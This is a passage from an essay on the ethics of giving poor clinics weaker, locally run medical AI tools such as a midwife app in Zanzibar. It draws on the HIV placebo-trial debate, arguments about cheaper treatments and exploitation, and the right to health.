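The floor gives the worst result here because it rejects an improvement and offers no alternative. Permanent approval prevents 3,000 harmful treatments in the first two years, but causes 700 more each year once the clinical officers arrive. A little over four years after their arrival, patients would have been better off if the ministry had never approved the app.

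The example suits the combined standard because the clinical officers arrive exactly when the approval expires. If they never came, and the ministry had no staff to repeat the comparison, letting the approval lapse would cause 2,000 extra harmful treatments a year. Renewing it automatically would prevent those treatments but defeat the purpose of an expiry date. One solution is to tie reviews to events as well as dates, so that a clinic has to reconsider the app when it gets a clinical officer or a reliable connection. A district office can track those changes without running another trial.

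The kind of minimum standard matters more than whether there is one. A limit on the overall error rate can keep out a tool that would help, but a ban on errors that a simple safeguard can prevent rarely will, because the developer can add the safeguard. For MAM-AI, such a standard might require checking every suggested dose against a table and every suggested drug against a list of those that newborns must not have. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), a survey of physicians and the public in Sweden, notes that developers set most performance targets themselves. A ministry could instead have midwives and local doctors decide which errors to ban, since they know which mistakes their clinics can't correct.

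## Whether it is fair to give people with less a weaker service

Even if a local model has passed a ministry's safety checks and patients do better with it than without it, some people would object to giving a poor village a service that a rich city would refuse. Doctors and philosophers have argued over a similar objection since the 1990s, when researchers tested cheap ways to stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

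### The HIV drug trials

In 1994, a trial called 076 showed that a long course of the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT) cut the share of babies infected with HIV from 25.5% to 8.3%. The course cost about $800 per mother. *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* (London, 2001) notes that the poor countries where researchers planned further trials spent about $8 per person on health care on average. Mothers on the long course also had to stop breastfeeding, which was often impractical where clean water was scarce, and many women first came to a clinic too late in pregnancy to start it.

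Researchers therefore tested shorter courses in Africa and Thailand, mostly against a placebo. Brody (2002) gives the results in *Ethical issues in clinical trials in developing countries*.

| Treatment | Comparison group received | Babies infected, comparison group | Babies infected, treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long course of zidovudine (076) | Placebo | 25.5% | 8.3% |
| Short course of zidovudine, Thailand | Placebo | 18.9% | 9.4% |
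| Two drugs before, during and after birth (PETRA trial) | Placebo | 16.5% | 7.8% |
| The same drugs during and after birth | Placebo | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| The same drugs during birth only | Placebo | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| Nevirapine during and after birth, Uganda | Brief course of zidovudine | 21.3% | 11.9% |

In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (1997), Angell condemned the placebo groups. She argued that researchers may compare two treatments only if they have no good reason to think one is better. The long course worked, so the comparison groups should have received it. She cited the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research that promised every participant the "best proven" treatment. She objected to replacing "best" with "local".

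Angell also compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers followed 412 poor Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972. The men did not receive penicillin even after it became widely available. Defenders of that study had also argued that the men probably wouldn't have been treated anyway.

The agencies that funded some of the HIV trials replied that the long course needed more medical monitoring than the countries could provide. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, they added that using placebo groups produced results faster and so spared more babies. Time reported that African researchers had themselves sought American sponsors, hoping to find a course their countries could afford.

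The PETRA results support the scientific part of this defence. Among women who took the drugs only during birth, 15.7% of babies were infected, compared with 16.5% in the placebo group, so the drugs did almost nothing. Without that placebo group, the 15.7% might have been compared with the 25.5% in the untreated group of the 076 trial. The drugs would then have looked like a big improvement, and health services might have adopted a useless treatment.

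The short course cost about $50, according to The New York Review of Books. For $80,000, a health service could give the long course to 100 women and prevent about 17 infections, or give the short course to 1,600 women and prevent about 150. (This uses the 076 and Thai results and ignores the cost of HIV tests and infant formula.)

A successful trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for the treatment. In its *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials*, Public Citizen complained that South Africa's government would not fund even a pilot programme, although South Africans had made up 52% of the participants in some of the research. A village that helps to test a local model could likewise find that nobody will pay to provide it afterwards.

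### What people receive and what they should receive

The defenders appealed to a local standard of care. The women in the placebo groups got no HIV drugs, but they wouldn't have got any outside the trials either. In a 2000 paper, London pointed out that "local standard of care" can mean either the treatment that people in a place actually receive or the treatment they ought to receive given what medicine knows.

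The first meaning makes it too easy to justify a bad trial. Brody imagines a rich country that gives a drug to everyone except a persecuted minority. Researchers could not fairly give members of that minority a placebo on the grounds that they would have received nothing anyway.

The second meaning can demand too much if it requires the best treatment available anywhere. Angell wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one. But as London points out, there was good reason to expect the short course to be less effective, so researchers in Angell's proposed trial would also have knowingly given some women worse treatment. Her principle would prevent anyone from testing a cheaper treatment they expected to be slightly weaker.

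London would ask which treatments a place could practically provide and sustain. Researchers can't justify a weaker treatment by poverty alone, because many poor people lack cheap, simple treatments that somebody could easily supply. But they don't have to match a treatment that depends on clean water and early clinic visits if nobody can arrange those. Brody proposes a similar test and concludes that the HIV trials were probably not unjust, though he notes some doubt about the Thai one because donated drugs became available before it began.

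The choice of standard makes a big difference to how we judge a local model for the midwife in Zanzibar:

- If the standard is what her patients get now, the model only has to improve on her memory, her manual and any colleague nearby.
- If it is the best care anywhere, the model has to match a fully trained midwife with a specialist on call. It would fail, and her patients would be left with what they have.
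- If it is what the ministry could provide and sustain, the model has to be at least as good as a printed card with the three signs for withholding magnesium sulfate, or a fixed-rule program that checks doses. Where there is a phone signal, it also has to compete with a hotline.

The third standard is the most sensible, but people can still disagree about what a ministry could provide, since some clinics lack a midwife only because nobody will pay one. London admits that he hasn't settled how hard people must try before they can call something unattainable. His standard also applies to the model, which the ministry can't sustain if a two-year grant pays for the phones and nobody will replace them afterwards.

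London's standard also gives researchers an ethical reason to test a local model against a printed card or a fixed-rule program. If a clinic could easily have either of these, the comparison group should get it.

### More people or better treatment

A ministry buying a tool is more like one choosing which drug to buy than like a researcher running an experiment. Persad and Emanuel (2016), in *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments*, make the strongest case for the cheaper option. At the time, HIV treatment based on the drug tenofovir cost about $150 per person per year. Treatment based on stavudine, an older drug that can damage nerves and cause a dangerous build-up of acid, cost about $60. The same budget could therefore treat two and a half times as many people with stavudine, and about 20 million people with HIV were getting no treatment.

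Persad and Emanuel argue that three principles of justice favour treating more people. Doing so usually produces more health for the money. It gives priority to the worst off, the people with no treatment. It also does more for equality, because giving the best drugs to a few patients in poor countries brings them closer to patients in rich countries but leaves them much better off than their untreated neighbours. In a later paper, *The Case for Resource Sensitivity* (2017), they defend using a cheaper cervical cancer test in Botswana than the ones doctors use in Chicago.

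Some campaigners replied that insisting on the best drugs would force companies to cut prices. Persad and Emanuel answer that prices might not fall, and that it is wrong to leave patients untreated without their consent to put pressure on a company. Marlink (2017), in *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, accepts that a cheap treatment can be right at some times and places, but warns that a partial solution can make people complacent. A ministry that has given every clinic a phone may feel less pressure to hire midwives.

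The argument for stavudine doesn't easily apply to local models. Doctors knew that stavudine suppressed HIV, while nobody has shown that a local model makes patients healthier. The worst-off people often have no suitable phone, so they would benefit only through a health worker who has one. A local model may not be cheaper, either. The cloud model at Penda's clinics in Nairobi cost four cents per patient, so where there is a good signal, a ministry could pay more for phones that run a weaker model.

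### Whether helping can be worse than doing nothing

People often criticise a company that offers poor people a bad deal more harshly than one that ignores them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought this was puzzling. He discussed the *non-worseness claim*, that a deal which benefits someone and has their consent can't be morally worse than leaving them alone. Applied to a company with a medical app, the argument goes as follows:

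1. The company does nothing wrong if it never offers the app to a village.
2. If it offers the app on unfair terms, the villagers are still better off than with no app.
3. The villagers understand the terms and accept them.
4. The deal harms nobody else.
5. Something that benefits people, has their consent and harms nobody else can't be morally worse than a permissible choice to leave them with nothing.
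6. Therefore, the unfair offer is no worse than no offer.

Malmqvist (2017), in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, rejects the fifth step for cases where a company takes advantage of an existing injustice. He is writing about companies that move drug trials to poor countries, but his argument also fits the app. Suppose officials have stolen the money for the village clinic, and the company can charge a high price only because the clinic has closed. By his argument, the company then commits two wrongs that it would avoid by staying away. It exploits the villagers, and it is complicit in the injustice that left them without a clinic.

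This explains why the company's conduct can be worse than neglect, but the idea of complicity needs limits. A charity that treats people for free in the same village is also there because of the injustice, yet few people would call it complicit. The difference seems to be that the company profits more because the clinic has closed. Even if Malmqvist is right about the company, the villagers would still be worse off if it left.

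*Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements* (Wenner, 2014) describes a second principle of Wertheimer's, about whether others should stop an unfair deal. Under this principle, even if the company is acting wrongly, others shouldn't prevent the deal if it benefits the weaker side and harms nobody else, and the weaker side has made a voluntary, informed and rational choice.

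Wenner accepts that blocking a single deal may only hurt the people it was meant to protect. But she argues that a rule covering every company could get them a better deal, much as a minimum wage can for workers. Poor communities compete to attract drug trials, so one that asks for more may lose the trial to another. If every company has to offer more, none can avoid the cost by going elsewhere. She suggests that regulators in the United States and the European Union could enforce such a rule by refusing to approve drugs tested on unfair terms, because companies need to sell there.

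The rule still has to leave companies a reason to take part. Suppose an app costs a company $2 per user and collects data worth $10 per user. If a rule makes the company spend $5 per user on training and repairs for the clinics, it still makes $3 per user and will probably stay. If the rule requires $9, the company loses money and leaves. Wenner acknowledges that research is needed to find out whether such rules would work in practice.

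### A donor who could do more with the same money

Imagine that two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, uses this case to explain a puzzle that the philosopher Joe Horton calls the *all or nothing problem*. Most people would accept two claims:

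1. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is a huge sacrifice.
2. It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you no more.

If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than just one. But then someone who is willing to save one child, but not both, ought to let both die.

Horton answers that the first claim depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms to save one child, you can't use the loss of your arms as an excuse for not saving both. If you still won't save both, you should save one. Pummer doubts this answer because it implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than their duty. It also judges two people differently when both keep their arms and let the children die, if only one of them had been willing to help.

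Pummer instead denies that the bad advice follows from the two claims. In another of his examples, you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will also kill you horribly. A second button would kill you in the same way, but would save the same hundred children and another child's foot. It would be wrong to press the first button when you could press the second, but absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that they must let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing or nothing.

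Suppose a donor has $100,000 that she has no duty to give away. She could put a local model in a group of clinics and prevent 10 deaths, or fund a nurse hotline for the same clinics and prevent 25, including the same 10. Choosing the model would be wrong, because 15 more people would die and she would save no money. This fits the argument in *Effective altruism for everyone* (Horton and Pummer, 2017) that people who are going to give to charity should give where their money does the most good. Her advisers should argue for the hotline, but if she will still only pay for AI, they should help her do the weaker project well rather than tell her to keep her money.

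This argument applies only if the options cost her about the same. A phone company with 500 unsold phones may be willing to donate them but not to pay four nurses. The comparison is also harder if the hotline would serve different villages, because some people the local model would have saved would then die.

Pummer's answer also makes the non-worseness claim less puzzling. He thinks saving the hundred children without the foot is wrong but still morally better than doing nothing. In the same way, we can criticise a company for making a poor offer when it could easily have made a better one, without thinking it should have made no offer. The cases aren't quite the same, though, because fairer terms would usually cost the company some of its profit.

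### Whether AI takes money from clinics

Some critics think even a useful AI tool can hurt poor patients by using up money that their clinics need. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the work of Paul Farmer, a doctor and anthropologist who held that good care needs staff, supplies, buildings, well-run systems and social support. An AI model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is little use to a clinic with no antibiotics. McCoy and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and point out that a month's fee for cloud computing could buy essential medicines instead.

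A local model avoids the cloud fee, but the phones it runs on still cost money and need charging. It can also fail for many of the same reasons as other AI tools. McCoy and colleagues describe a Google program for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes, which did very well in early tests but then failed in Thailand because of problems with staff training, internet access, lighting and patients' trust.

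These examples show that AI can waste money where clinics lack the basics, but not how much of that money would otherwise have gone to clinics. McCoy and colleagues propose that funders pair their spending on AI with a proportional investment in the health system. They aren't calling for a halt to medical AI, and they don't think a single test of readiness would suit every country.

The usual reply is that the budgets aren't interchangeable. MAM-AI began as an entry in a Google contest, and Google wouldn't have spent the prize money on midwives in Zanzibar instead. Health funders also set money aside for particular purposes. Persad and Emanuel mention $77 million that UNITAID, an international health agency, offered for moving patients to tenofovir. A ministry couldn't have spent that on nurses. But UNITAID chose that restriction, and Persad and Emanuel argue that funders should be willing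 to move money to where people need it most.

There is little direct evidence for either side. The closest evidence comes from debates about research in poorer countries. Bioethics Today's *The Potential for Infrastructure Benefits and the Responsiveness Requirement* reports that clinical trials might improve local care by teaching clinicians new skills, but that essentially no data show that they do. It adds that trials can divert local resources from patients to research.

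Even when the money is separate, the project uses local staff time. Training 500 nurses for two days takes 1,000 working days, about as much as four nurses work in a year. Supervisors who bring updates to remote clinics also have less time for other problems. A ministry could measure these effects by comparing staff time, vacancies and drug shortages in districts with and without the tool, before and after it arrives.

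### The right to health

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a treaty that recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health. General Comment 14, a United Nations committee's influential but non-binding guidance on this right, calls for health care that is available, accessible, acceptable and of good quality. Poor countries don't have to achieve all of this at once, but they must move towards it as quickly and effectively as they can.

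*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (Prince, Ong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this right can create a duty to provide AI. It says governments shouldn't needlessly restrict a tool that clearly improves care or access at a reasonable cost, and may have to pay for it. The paper also argues that governments don't have to choose between clinics and AI, because AI may be one way to extend ordinary care. But it says that AI should not take resources from basic health needs, and that much of its analysis applies to rich countries.

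They also warn that poor care can be worse than no care, because a wrong diagnosis or treatment can injure someone who would otherwise have been left alone. Even when a tool helps on average, the people it harms still have a complaint. Prince and colleagues argue that a better average isn't enough if the people harmed come mostly from groups already the worst off. An English-only app could have this effect if it helped nurses who read English well and confused those in poorer districts who don't.

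Prince and colleagues would accept a slight loss of quality if many more people got care that was still good enough. MAM-AI probably does not meet this condition when it gives advice on treatment. In Ren's test, it left out most of the facts that doctors wanted, and about one in six of its answers was potentially harmful. A small model that only helps a health worker decide whom to refer would be more likely to be good enough.

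The right to health also becomes more demanding as technology improves and spreads. A local model might be a fair offer to a village with no signal, but a poor one once a phone mast arrives. This partly answers Marlink's worry about complacency, because a government that gives out phones still has a duty to plan for what comes next, such as by setting a date for connecting the clinic or a budget for a midwife.

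### Three cases

Volunteers who write a free offline app for midwives and collect no data don't profit from the shortage of midwives, so they aren't exploiting anyone, and Malmqvist's complaint about complicity doesn't apply. They have no duty to build the app. But if they polish its design when the same work could add a dose check, they make the wrong choice, for the same reason as the donor who funds the weaker service, though that doesn't mean they should build nothing.

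All of this assumes that the app helps. Anyone can copy a free app to a phone, even where no ministry has checked it, so volunteers who release an untested medical app are risking other people's health.

**A company offers a free app to people with no other source of advice and collects their conversations.** Having no alternative doesn't in itself make their consent worthless. Brody argues that coercion normally involves a threat to make someone worse off, whereas a very good offer gives them an extra option. He thinks the real danger is exploitation, where one side uses its stronger position to keep most of the benefit. In the HIV trials, his remedy was to guarantee participants treatment in later pregnancies. The company could similarly guarantee its users free access to any better version it builds with their data.

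But the deal may not meet Wertheimer's conditions when the user is a health worker. The midwife accepts the terms, but the conversations are about her patients, who may never have heard of the company. If a patient's HIV status leaks, the deal has harmed someone who didn't agree to it. A local model can answer questions without sending anything to its maker, so the company could let people use the app without sharing data. A rule requiring every company to do this would keep companies that respect privacy from being at a disadvantage. It might also drive away companies that can't make money without the data.

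**A ministry gives clinics a local model and cancels their nurse posts.** The non-worseness claim does not justify this, because the ministry is taking away a service that people already had. The model may be better than an empty clinic, but the ministry caused the clinic to be empty. London's standard also counts against the ministry, which was paying the nurses last year and so has to show that it can't keep paying them.

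Persad and Emanuel's argument could still sometimes support the decision, because they deny that people who already receive a service have a stronger claim than people who don't. Suppose the ministry cancels 100 nursing posts that cost $5,000 a year each and spends the $500,000 on 1,000 community health workers, with drugs and supervision, in villages that had nobody. Many more people might get care, but mainly because of the health workers, whom the ministry could hire without the model. If the savings leave the health budget instead, patients lose their nurses and nobody else gets care. That would be very hard to reconcile with a duty to move towards better care as quickly as possible.

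If a ministry's budget has collapsed and it can't pay nurses with or without a useful model, withholding the model would only make things worse for their patients. The situation is different if the ministry cancels nursing posts because it has the model. To tell the two situations apart, we can ask whether the ministry would have cancelled the posts if the model had never existed.
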